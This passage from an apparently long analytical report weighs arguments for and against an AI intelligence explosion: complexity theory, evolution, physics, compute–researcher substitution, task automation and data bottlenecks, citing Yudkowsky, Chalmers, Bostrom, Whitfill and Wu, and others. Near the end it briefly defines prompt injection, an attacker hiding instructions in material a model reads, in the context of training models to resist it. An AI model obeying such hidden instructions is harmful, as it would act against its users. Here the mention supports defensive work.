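2. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals can.
3. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
4. These small rewards never add up to anything important.

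Gwern disputes every step. The first relies on theorems that usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but people often need neither an exact answer nor a method that handles the worst case. By 2007, researchers had found a round trip through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. They have found exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities. People can also change the problem, for example by painting guide lines on a warehouse floor so that a robot doesn't need to see as well as a person.

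The second step leaves out what computer scientists call constant factors. Complexity theory describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, not how fast a particular machine does each piece of it. Better code and specialized chips can make one machine hundreds or thousands of times faster than another, even when the work grows at the same steep rate for both. Complexity limits also apply to human brains. Chess and Go are very hard by the standards of complexity theory, yet machines now play both far better than any person.

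Gwern disputes the last two steps, arguing that small advantages can decide contests. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was about 2882, while the leading program in 2016 had a rating of 3358. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of about 94% per game against him. If we ignore draws, the program would win a best-of-five match about 99.8% of the time. Similarly, a shipping company that plans its routes 1% better than its competitors could have a major advantage, because its profit margin may be only a few per cent.

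These replies work well against the claim that AI can't get far ahead of people. They are less effective against the claim that self-improvement fades out, because beating a rival is different from designing a successor. The chess program that would easily beat Carlsen, for example, couldn't write a better chess program.

Gwern also objects that Naam assumes a fixed amount of computing, whereas a capable AI could acquire more. That objection doesn't apply to a software intelligence explosion, where the stock of chips is fixed. If designing better AI is hard in the way Naam suspects, β will be high and the self-improvement loop will fade. We can't determine from complexity theory whether it is that hard, and Gwern concludes that anyone who wants to derive limits on AI from the theory needs a much more detailed analysis.

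Walsh also includes complexity among his six arguments. He concedes that much of the theory concerns worst cases, but notes that some problems are hard even to solve approximately. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve every problem, only far more than people can. That answers the argument as a claim about what a superintelligence could do, but leaves open how hard it would be to build one.

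### Intelligence and its surroundings

Chollet's main argument was that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a civilization as well as a brain. A human brain placed in an octopus's body might never learn to use eight arms, and children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities. People with exceptionally high IQs seldom have equally exceptional power over the world. He thought civilization, with its books, tools and institutions, is what lets us solve hard problems. Civilization has been improving itself for thousands of years, and a smarter AI would be just one more contributor to that improvement.

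He supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replies that we don't live in a world where every possible problem is equally likely. Suppose a coin lands heads 73% of the time. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for that coin and bad for most others. A rule that learns from past flips does almost as well after a couple of hundred flips and also works for coins with any other bias. Our world has many regular patterns, so a more general method can perform almost as well as a specialized one.

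Yudkowsky also cites the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero against the idea that an AI must grow up inside a culture. AlphaGo Zero used none of the knowledge that human players had built up through a long history of recorded games and teaching, yet it became far stronger than any human after three days of playing against itself. He accepts that every mind needs some experience of its environment, but that doesn't mean an AI needs enough experience to slow it down.

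Go is an unusually favourable case, however. A program can play millions of games with little time or compute for each, and the rules determine who won. An AI trying to improve AI has to train models to test its ideas, which takes much more of both. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can do without human knowledge when practice is easy and the results are clear. Whether that carries over to AI research depends on how much the need for experiments slows the research.

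On high IQs, Yudkowsky's reply is more convincing. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than anyone else's and didn't run ten thousand times faster. All humans have much the same kind of brain, so we can learn little from the small differences between them about what a very different mind could do.

Chollet's boldest claim was that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had the same computers, progress might be 50 times faster. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate implies only about an eightfold gain, though it is for adding researchers instead of speeding them up. Even an eightfold gain would be large enough to contradict Chollet's claim. But it is so far below a thousandfold that he had a point about other inputs also limiting research.

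Chollet called an intelligence explosion impossible, but his evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Yudkowsky argues only that Chollet's arguments don't rule out an explosion, and he doesn't claim to have shown that one will happen.

### Getting better at getting better

One of the arguments Walsh considers strongest is based on the difference between being good at a task and being able to get better at it. In 2016, deep learning, the method behind today's neural networks, was producing rapid gains in speech and image recognition. But recognizing speech better did not make a system better at improving deep learning, which people still had to do. People also find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to get better at learning in general.

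Yampolskiy replies to Walsh that a superintelligence would by definition beat humans at everything, including AI research. This reply assumes a superintelligence already exists, when the dispute is about whether self-improvement can get that far. Yampolskiy seems to see the problem, since he calls this objection probably the strongest of Walsh's.

Walsh's example is out of date, since AI systems now write code and run experiments for the companies that develop them. But his distinction still matters, because an AI could take over much of a researcher's work and still be poor at finding the ideas that lead to a better learning algorithm.

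One of his weaker arguments is that speed alone isn't intelligence, since a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has run the experiment, and that a dog with thousands of years to practise might manage a decent game. This disagreement doesn't matter much here, because the case for an explosion relies on better designs as well as faster ones.

Walsh also says there is nothing special about human intelligence, so we shouldn't expect runaway growth to start as soon as machines exceed it. Yampolskiy replies that a human with unlimited time and memory could compute anything a computer can. By that standard an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory would be just as special, so his reply doesn't answer Walsh. But Walsh's point also counts against an early wall, because if human intelligence is an arbitrary point on a long scale, there is no particular reason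 for progress to stop there.

Walsh and Yampolskiy disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and doubted only that it would improve at a runaway pace. Yampolskiy had earlier published nearly the same objections, and he concludes only that he is more inclined than Walsh to think a singularity will happen.

### Loops that ran out

Feedback loops are common, and they don't usually end in explosions. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, the software engineer Steve Newman imagines a manufacturer that spends its profits on research, uses the results to earn higher profits, and eventually supplies the whole world and then other planets. No real company has done this, and Newman gives an example to show why. A company that spends $10 million a year making widgets invests $5 million in a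 process that is 3% more efficient. The process saves $300,000 a year, so the company needs more than 16 years to recover its investment and can't pay for an accelerating series of improvements.

The calculation is right, and it shows that a loop can fail to sustain itself, but the result depends on the size of the company. If the company spent $1 billion a year on widgets, the same improvement would save $30 million a year and pay for itself in two months. An idea costs the same to discover however widely people use it. AI software benefits from this more than most products, because a developer can apply one improvement to every copy of a model.

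Newman's other examples are real feedback loops. Teachers train other teachers, but teaching doesn't get endlessly better. Better chips help engineers design still better chips, without runaway improvement. Smartphone sales and capabilities grew explosively from 2010 until about 2015, when the market was saturated. These loops all followed an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. Newman expects AI to follow an S-curve too, or more likely a series of them.

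Where an S-curve flattens depends on what limits it. According to Newman, human intelligence limits how good teachers can become, but self-improving AI would raise its own intelligence. Limits can also come after enormous growth, as two of his other examples show. Smartphone sales levelled off only after the phones had reached most of their market, and an invasive species may stop spreading only when it has covered all the territory it can reach.

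Chollet had similarly used examples such as empires and personal investment to argue that self-improving systems can't achieve exponential progress in practice. Yudkowsky answered that world economic output has grown exponentially. This refutes Chollet's claim as he stated it, but growth of a few per cent a year isn't an explosion.

One of Newman's arguments does place the wall near human level. Today's models learn largely from human writing, which may do little to teach them to outperform humans, so progress could become harder just as AI starts to match its developers. A commenter on the essay who worked at OpenAI replied that capable AI systems could produce their own training material, much as mathematicians learn from one another's proofs. Newman accepted that a period of rapid acceleration was possible. He argued only that it isn't inevitable, because each generation of AI might at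 some point bring a smaller improvement than the last.

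## Why expect the limits to lie far above human ability?

People who expect an early wall have to explain why self-improvement would run out near human level in particular. Supporters of the late-wall view doubt there is such a reason. They argue that human intelligence is just where evolution happened to get to, and that nothing marks it as the point where progress becomes hard. But an explosion also requires improvements to keep coming quickly over a long stretch above that level, which is much harder to show.

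### From AI to AI++

Chalmers divides the route to superintelligence into three stages. In his terms, AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is superintelligence. He argues for each step separately, so that a sceptic has to say which one fails.

Part of Chalmers's case for AI is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should manage it much faster. He argues that the step from AI to AI+ depends on an "extendible method", a way of making intelligent systems that is itself easy to improve. He expects machine learning to be extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Human reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce smarter children. Copying a brain neuron by neuron isn't clearly extendible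 either, because a more accurate copy is only more like the original.

Today's training methods may not all be able to take AI past human performance. A model that learned only by imitating human writing might, like the copied brain, keep approaching human performance without passing it. Training on tasks that a computer can check has no such built-in limit, but it works only for skills that someone knows how to check.

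The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on the proportionality thesis, and Chalmers considers three ways it could fail. Humans might already be near the upper limit of possible intelligence, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached it. Humans might not be clever enough to start the process, but they can already write programs and simulate physical systems. He takes the third possibility, diminishing returns, more seriously. He answers that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. If small differences between designers matter so much, a 10% gain in intelligence might produce a gain of well over 10% in the next generation.

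Self-improvement could also get stuck at a design that no small change would improve, even if much better designs exist, like a walker who only goes uphill and ends up on top of a small hill. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely to happen early, because a design can vary in an enormous number of ways. A designer can also recognize a better design that is quite different from the current one and switch directly to it, which he calls "hill-leaping".

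Thorstad objects that Chalmers offers hardly any evidence for the proportionality thesis beyond the Turing comparison. Turing worked at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his success is weak evidence about the fiftieth generation of self-improving machines. The comparison also fails to separate intelligence from the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad says many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design such systems. And self-improvement continues only if each designer passes on the ability to design, but it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything.

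This is a fair criticism. In a 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers wrote that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ was possible, and that he was disappointed that none of them had focused on the proportionality thesis. He also repeated a parody of Good's argument that a teacher in one of his audiences had offered, in which a superteacher teaches people to be even better teachers, who teach better teachers still, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers suggests that the limits of the human brain would cause teaching to have diminishing returns, and that AI design might be different. That may be so, but someone has to show it, because the two arguments have the same form.

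The thesis is at least testable. If each generation takes as long to develop as the last, the thesis roughly means that r, the returns to research, is at least 1.

### Effort and difficulty

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom split the speed of self-improvement into two parts:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-adjusted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each additional unit of intelligence takes. Suppose the system does all its own research, and doubling its intelligence doubles the effort it supplies. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Growth is hyperbolic only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises.

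Bostrom based his example of falling recalcitrance on the history of computing. He imagined a system whose capacity doubles every 18 months under constant human effort, roughly in line with Moore's law and software improvements. The same effort produces larger and larger gains, so recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capacity. If the system also contributes, at first matching the human effort and then supplying more as it improves, its capacity follows the hyperbolic curve of Bostrom's model, which goes to infinity at 18 months.

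Thorstad rejects both historical assumptions. The effort behind Moore's law wasn't constant, as Bloom and colleagues found, and computers did not become twice as intelligent each time the number of transistors doubled.

The rise in effort matters less than Thorstad suggests. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each additional unit, not for each doubling. By 2014, engineers were adding about three million times as many transistors to a chip each year as in 1971, with only 18 times the effort, so the effort per additional transistor had fallen about 165,000-fold. If transistor count were a good measure of intelligence, using Bloom and colleagues' estimate for chips in Bostrom's model would delay the singularity only from 18 months to about 23.

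But Thorstad's other point could invalidate the model. If each doubling of transistors adds a fixed number of points to intelligence, as it roughly did to chess ratings, then each point became harder to gain between 1971 and 2014. If the system's research effort also rises only in proportion to those points, growth won't even be exponential. Bostrom's formula doesn't determine which scale to use. That depends on how much more research a better system can do, which someone has to measure.

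Thorstad also considers Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Developers could simplify an emulated brain so that it runs faster, train a system on the whole Library of Congress, or buy better hardware. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason to think they would be large or sustained enough to produce superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough, or that a system's progress might speed up once it can apply general reasoning to its own design. Thorstad replies that there is no evidence for either possibility. He is right, but his objection shows only that recalcitrance might be high.

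### What evolution suggests

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much further improvement a mind gets from using its intelligence to improve itself. He compares this self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron can release more neutrons. He looks for evidence in evolution, the only process known to have produced human intelligence.

In the first artificial reactor, in 1942, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If they had all emerged immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky thinks an AI could similarly improve very quickly by rewriting its own code or renting computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

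He argues that evolution shows no sign of steeply diminishing returns to intelligence. By his rough dates, it took 3.2 million years to get from the early human relative *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but only another 1.8 million to get to *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, the second step should have taken much longer than the first.

Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so the improvement in intelligence didn't require an exponential increase in hardware. Human brains use about 20% of the body's energy. When brains became more efficient, they could have shrunk and saved energy, but they grew instead, so additional thinking must still have been worth the energy it used.

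Evolution did all this inefficiently. In a population of 500,000, a mutation that gives a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading to everyone, and doing so takes about 875 generations. Engineers can plan several changes together and test them much sooner. Yudkowsky concludes that if an unplanned process kept making progress, researchers who are themselves getting smarter should make it much faster.

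One problem is that natural selection probably favoured intelligence more strongly in the later steps, as early humans came to depend more on their brains. Yudkowsky accepts this, but replies that returns can't have become very small, because mutations with tiny advantages rarely spread. This shows that intelligence continued to help early humans survive and reproduce, but those benefits may not rise in step with the ability to design a better mind.

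A more serious objection is that humans may owe most of their advantage over chimpanzees to a one-time change, the start of cumulative culture. Language and writing let people build on what earlier generations learned, and there are far more people than chimpanzees. No single human could have built a Moon rocket from scratch. If culture explains most of the gap, a machine slightly smarter than a human wouldn't necessarily get a comparable advantage from better algorithms.

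Yudkowsky argues that humans have probably crossed some thresholds but are unlikely to have crossed them all. For example, people can't rewrite their own mental algorithms or copy what they know directly into another brain. It is reasonable to expect some of these abilities to matter a lot, but we can't learn how much from the fossil record.

Yudkowsky also gives some evidence for the other side. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so he infers that very recent evolution hasn't strongly selected for larger brains. Either greater intelligence stopped bringing much evolutionary benefit or larger brains stopped adding much intelligence. Difficult births might explain some of this, but he doubts that they explain all of it.

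### Stopping at the level of a very smart human

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that we shouldn't expect a self-improving system to stop at the level of a very smart human. One of the two reasons in his later paper is that there is no known reason for the difficulty of building minds to rise sharply just above human level. He compares human intelligence to icing on a cake, because humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structure. It would be odd if engineers who could build that shared structure found the rest just as hard to build.

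His other reason is that self-improvement should usually either stall or accelerate. A system that improves itself too little gets stuck without outside help, while one that improves itself enough becomes better at making further improvements and soon leaves human level behind. He calls this "bottleneck or breakthrough" and expects only a narrow range of systems to fall in between.

The range may be wider than he thought. On Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate, even a loop with an r of 2 accelerates only gradually, and one with an r slightly below 1 would make useful progress for years before fading.

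Progress may also get harder near human level because, as Newman points out, AI models learn largely from human writing. Yudkowsky's comparison assumed that engineers would build minds step by step, much as evolution had, starting with simpler animals. But current models learned to write essays and computer code directly from people who could already do both. We therefore can't rely on evolution alone to predict where AI research will become hard. Models could still pass human level, especially since developers now also train them by trial and error.

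### One mind or a whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky at length, expects improvement to come from the whole economy and not from one mind. According to Yudkowsky's summary, which he notes Hanson hadn't confirmed, new technology comes from billions of people and machines who trade, specialize and build on each other's work, so a single AI as capable as a human would add very little. In this view, economic growth would speed up gradually as AI became cheaper and did more of the work, and no single system would get far ahead of the rest.

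This is a strong objection to the idea of an AI in a basement improving itself until it overtakes the world. It fits what has happened so far, since thousands of people at several companies develop the most advanced systems, using chips that many other companies help to make. But it isn't an argument for an early wall. Hanson predicted that once machines could replace human workers, the world economy would double every month to every year, compared with every couple of decades now. At the monthly rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, which would be an explosion spread across an economy unless something stopped it.

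Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's model includes no machine smarter than the smartest humans. In Hanson's model, computers run copies of human brains, which adds workers without making them more capable. Hanson answered that leaving something out of a model doesn't mean he thinks it is negligible.

Yudkowsky also doubts that a large population has as much combined brainpower as its size implies. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won in 62 moves. Yudkowsky thinks this suggests that people combine their thinking badly, and that a well-designed AI could compete with a very large number of them.

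However, the game also supports Hanson's side. The World Team played far better than its strongest members could have played alone, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. The game may even understate what a large group can do, because many of the voters were weak players with little to add, and people in an economy can divide work between specialists instead of voting on every step. Neither man's account fully settles whether one AI could pull ahead, but that question is separate from how far AI as a whole could go.

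### What physics allows

The physical argument for a late wall begins with a comparison between brains and computers, for which the table gives rough figures. The energy figures are for a signal at a synapse (a connection between two neurons) and a simple arithmetic operation on an AI chip.

| | Brain | Computer chip |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | a neuron fires about 100 times a second | billions of steps a second |
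| Width of a basic part | neuron cell body: about 50,000 atoms | transistor: about 10 atoms |
| Energy | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per signal | about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation |
| Energy, compared with the thermodynamic limit | about 700,000 times | about 240 million times |

The speed figures come from Yudkowsky, and the transistor width comes from Thorstad. At a hundred firings a second, anything a person does in one second can involve only about a hundred neural steps in sequence, however many neurons work in parallel. Comparing widths overstates the chip's advantage, because one neuron does much more than one transistor.

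The brain's energy figure is based on a power use of 20 watts and 100 trillion synapses, each carrying a hundred signals a second. The true signal rate is probably lower, which would mean more energy per signal. The chip is Nvidia's H100, which uses up to 700 watts to perform about a million billion low-precision operations a second. On these figures, the brain is far more energy-efficient, although a signal and an operation aren't the same amount of work.

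The thermodynamic limit, known as Landauer's limit, is the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases one bit of information. It equals k · T · ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A signal or an operation involves more than one bit, so the room for improvement is smaller than the last row suggests, though still very large. Designs that avoid erasing information could in principle go below the limit. There is therefore no physical reason to expect computing to stop improving at the level of the human brain.

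But intelligence may not rise in proportion to computing. Suppose engineers could get 700,000 times as much computing as the brain does from the same energy. If intelligence rose in proportion, the result would be hard to imagine. If each tenfold increase in computing instead added the same amount of intelligence, there would be only about six such gains left. Whether that is a lot depends on the size of each gain, which we can't work out from physics.

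Research may also never get close to what physics allows. Spacecraft could in principle travel at almost the speed of light, but none has reached even a thousandth of it. The brain proves that human-level intelligence can run on about 20 watts, but there is no similar proof for superintelligence. The closest example is the mathematician John von Neumann, whose scientific output, Yudkowsky observes, was well over twice an average person's, though his brain doesn't seem to have been even twice as large. Better design can evidently take intelligence somewhat beyond the human average without much more hardware, but no brain shows how far this can continue.

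Yudkowsky also argues that human thinking is badly designed, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. This shows that minds could be better in some ways. But computers have been better than people at arithmetic for generations, and for most of that time this didn't make them any good at research. A software intelligence explosion depends on how much better the algorithms for doing research can get.

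### Speed, copying and shared learning

Some gains don't require better thinking. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) start from a machine that can do AI research as well as the best humans. Even if designing a cleverer machine turned out to be too hard, this one could still run on faster hardware. Signals in the brain take about a millisecond, so they consider a thousandfold speed-up from electronic parts a conservative estimate.

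They suggest that such a machine could go from a schoolchild's knowledge of physics to relativity in a day. Einstein took about nine years after leaving school, so a little over three days would be closer, but that is still far faster than Einstein.

The ability to copy AIs may matter even more. Society has to train every human expert from scratch, and loses that expertise when the person dies. Developers could copy an expert AI and have a whole team at once. The copies could share what they learned much faster than people can through speech or writing. Loosemore and Goertzel accept that if the first such AI needed a supercomputer, there might be only hundreds of copies for a while. They think this would slow only the early stages, because hardware would get cheaper and the AI would help improve it.

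Their argument avoids the weakest part of Chalmers's, the assumption that each machine can design a more intelligent one. But they also use a weaker standard for an explosion. They count a machine that thinks a thousand times faster as a thousand times more intelligent, which Chalmers doesn't, and would call even a century-long climb to that level "an explosion of sorts". A climb that took a century wouldn't have to accelerate much, so it might not be an intelligence explosion as this report uses the term.

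The main objection is that research involves more than thinking. Loosemore and Goertzel reply that laboratories complain about a shortage of good scientists, not about slow experiments. They say it would be a strange coincidence if science had reached the limits of both its talent and its experiments at the same time. They are probably right that more scientists would find faster ways to do experiments. But this shows only that some speed-up is possible, not that a thousandfold one is, because experiments could soon become the limit once scientists were plentiful.

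Yudkowsky suggests checking whether a laboratory closes at night so that its staff can sleep. If it does, people are the main limit on its work, and researchers who never slept would speed it up. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, book every minute on their telescopes and accelerators, so if they thought faster, they would mostly spend more time waiting. AI research is limited to some extent by both people and equipment. People still have to decide what to try, but training runs continue through the night, and everyone wants more time on the same chips.

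Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses over five years. He thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs, even if its algorithms were no better than ours. At a thousand times human speed, those five years of thinking would take less than two days. But the project spent most of its money on the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking would not have built those plants in two days.

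## Could shortages of computing power, data or time stop the process?

Self-improving AI might supply plenty of thinking but run short of something else it needs, such as computing power, data or time. The Manhattan Project similarly needed factories as well as physicists. How much a shortage would matter depends on whether extra thinking can make up for it.

### Thinkers and experiments

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Suppose AI research needs two inputs, compute for experiments (K) and thinkers (L). The usual formula for research effort is

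F = [γ · K^s + (1 − γ) · L^s]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

and γ is the weight on compute. The table shows what happens if the two inputs start out equally important and a laboratory gets a million times as many thinkers but no more compute.

| σ | Research effort, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 0 | the same |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times |
| 2 | about 250,000 times |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinkers and experiments, is 0, the two have to come in fixed proportions, so adding thinkers without adding experiments doesn't increase research effort. For any σ below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed supply of experiments limits research effort however many thinkers are added. Above 1, they are substitutes, because researchers can make up for missing experiments by designing better ones or by learning the same things from smaller ones.

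Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into the growth equation for AI software:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ

Here θ sets the scale, φ is the same as 1 − β in the earlier version, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. Once AI can do everything a human researcher does, L grows with A while K stays fixed. A software intelligence explosion then requires one of the following:

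- If σ is above 1, φ + λ must exceed 1. This is the familiar condition that r is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, φ + (1 − γ)λ must exceed 1, which is harder to meet because only the thinkers' share of the work counts.
- If σ is below 1, φ itself must exceed 1, so ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved.

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible because it would allow a fixed team of humans to set off an explosion without AI's help. So if σ is below 1, a software intelligence explosion is unlikely.

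### Evidence from AI companies' spending

If salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to do research as cheaply as possible should increase its compute per researcher by σ%. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated σ from the mix of staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 yearly observations.

They took staff numbers from the data company PitchBook and training compute from Epoch AI, and used cloud providers' chip rental prices as the price of compute. Some salaries came from company accounts, and others from job advertisements and salary websites. They had no direct figures for research compute. The press had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every company in every year.

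Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes. But they also tried a version in which the useful input is the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Each of these experiments needs more compute as the models grow. In this version σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ were 0, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

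The pattern mostly survived changes to the data and method:

| Data or method | σ, using total research compute | σ, using near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Leaving out 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

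The two versions give different results because the price falls in one and rises in the other. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as companies do when they replace an expensive input with a cheap one. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to salaries. If companies spent a growing share on these experiments even as the price rose, they probably couldn't do without them.

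It is hard to choose between the versions. If total compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the analysis shouldn't have changed the estimate, yet it changed from 2.58 to −0.10. But a fixed ratio of research compute to training compute implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. They describe the results of all their checks as similar, but the 0.89 in the table is slightly below 1, so the version that generally favours an explosion doesn't do so in every check.

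OpenAI's experience is consistent with a shortage of experiments. In an October 2026 essay, Naam reports that, per researcher, the company used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Bigger experiments, or the time people took to decide what to run, could also explain the difference.

Even with a σ near 0, a lack of compute wouldn't halt progress. Automating the thinking would bring at most a one-off jump in research effort, after which software would improve more and more slowly, as it does with a research team of fixed size. Building more chips would raise the limit on research effort. AI researchers might also raise it if they were better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, a skill that Whitfill and Wu's model holds constant. If experiments a thousandth of the usual size were just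 as informative, the same chips could run a thousand times as many.

### More workers and more skills

AIs that do research also need chips to run on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, focuses on this use of compute. In the simplest growth models, enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, by the same logic, some number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

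Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks and separates software progress into capability (the share of tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute). The tasks are complements, with a middle estimate of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between them.

With that value, AI that could do half the tasks could increase research output at most about sixfold, however many copies were running, because people would still have to do the other half. If it could do 90% of them, the maximum would be about 370-fold. But if the AI could do nearly everything and the company had only enough chips to run as many AI researchers as it had human ones, output could at most double.

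Each kind of progress has its own returns. The efficiency returns, r_E, are the familiar r, applied to running AI. The capability returns, r_C, work the same way but count doublings in the maximum output that the remaining human tasks allow. An explosion requires

r* = min(r_E, r_C) > 1

The weaker return decides the outcome because progress in efficiency and progress in capability can't substitute for each other. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the number of AI workers grows, but they still have to wait for people to finish the tasks that AI can't do. If only capability improves fast enough, the same chips run no more AI workers than before, and those workers have to cover more and more tasks.

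Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has been rising about 2.5-fold a year, based mainly on how much less compute models need to run at a given level of performance. The number of research staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Comparing the two rates on a logarithmic scale gives an r_E of 1.07, barely above the dividing line of 1.

The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizon, which doubled every 131 days in the data Tadepalli uses. About 46% of that growth came from software and the rest from more compute. From the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli infers that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. This gives an r_C of 3.45, well above 1.

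Both estimates are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded 1. Only the capability returns did in 37%, only the efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in 7%. The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. The more informative result is that efficiency was the weaker return in 80% of the simulations. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth.

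The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it doesn't settle the question Whitfill and Wu raised. If experiments are another necessary input, an explosion has to meet a further condition, and the 49% figure is too high. The figure could also be too low, because the model assumes AI never fully automates research and treats superhuman judgement about what to research as just another gain in efficiency. In either case, tasks that only people can do would slow progress for as long as AI couldn't do them.

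### Learning without enough examples

Factories can make more chips, but some of the data that AI would need may not exist yet. The Transformer news article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* presents both sides of the dispute over whether a lack of data could slow AI progress.

The optimists' case starts with mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. An AI can produce many problems and attempted solutions, keep the ones that pass the check, and use them to train its successor. Developers call this synthetic data. They also build simulated environments where a model can practise a task repeatedly and receive a score.

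Today's models still need far more examples than people do. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of what the self-driving company Waymo needed. Davidson takes such comparisons as evidence that much better learning algorithms are possible, and expects automated researchers to find them quickly. An algorithm that could learn law and drug discovery from a few examples would probably need little data to learn physical work too. But the 20 hours leave out the some 17 years the teenager has already spent learning how objects and people move. The comparison also doesn't show how long it would take to find a better algorithm.

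Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence. He told Transformer that a lack of data would slow AI research itself, because choosing promising experiments and running a computing cluster the size of a small city take experience that nobody has fully written down. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described what they were doing, it would take months to gather enough recordings, and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. He expects such delays to stretch an AI takeoff over several more years.

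Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for several leading AI developers, says a shortage of human experts is already slowing the work. For example, training models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, requires specialists in such attacks, and there are very few good ones. He warns that rushing produces "slop".

Synthetic data doesn't easily solve this. A model that represents a messy workplace poorly can't simulate it accurately enough to train the next model. Some feedback is also slow for reasons unrelated to AI. News India Times' *The AI Folks Don’t Seem to Understand Intelligence* gives the example of cancer research, where living systems can take years to respond to an experiment. A smarter researcher might choose better treatments to test, but would still have to wait for the results.

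AI research gets some feedback quickly and some slowly. A laboratory can measure a new model's score within days, but may not know for years whether a line of research was worth pursuing. So self-improvement might continue in software and mathematics but progress slowly elsewhere. AI could then be far better than people at designing AI without being superintelligent. This would delay progress rather than stop it permanently, because people and machines can collect more data. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers.

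### Running many agents at once

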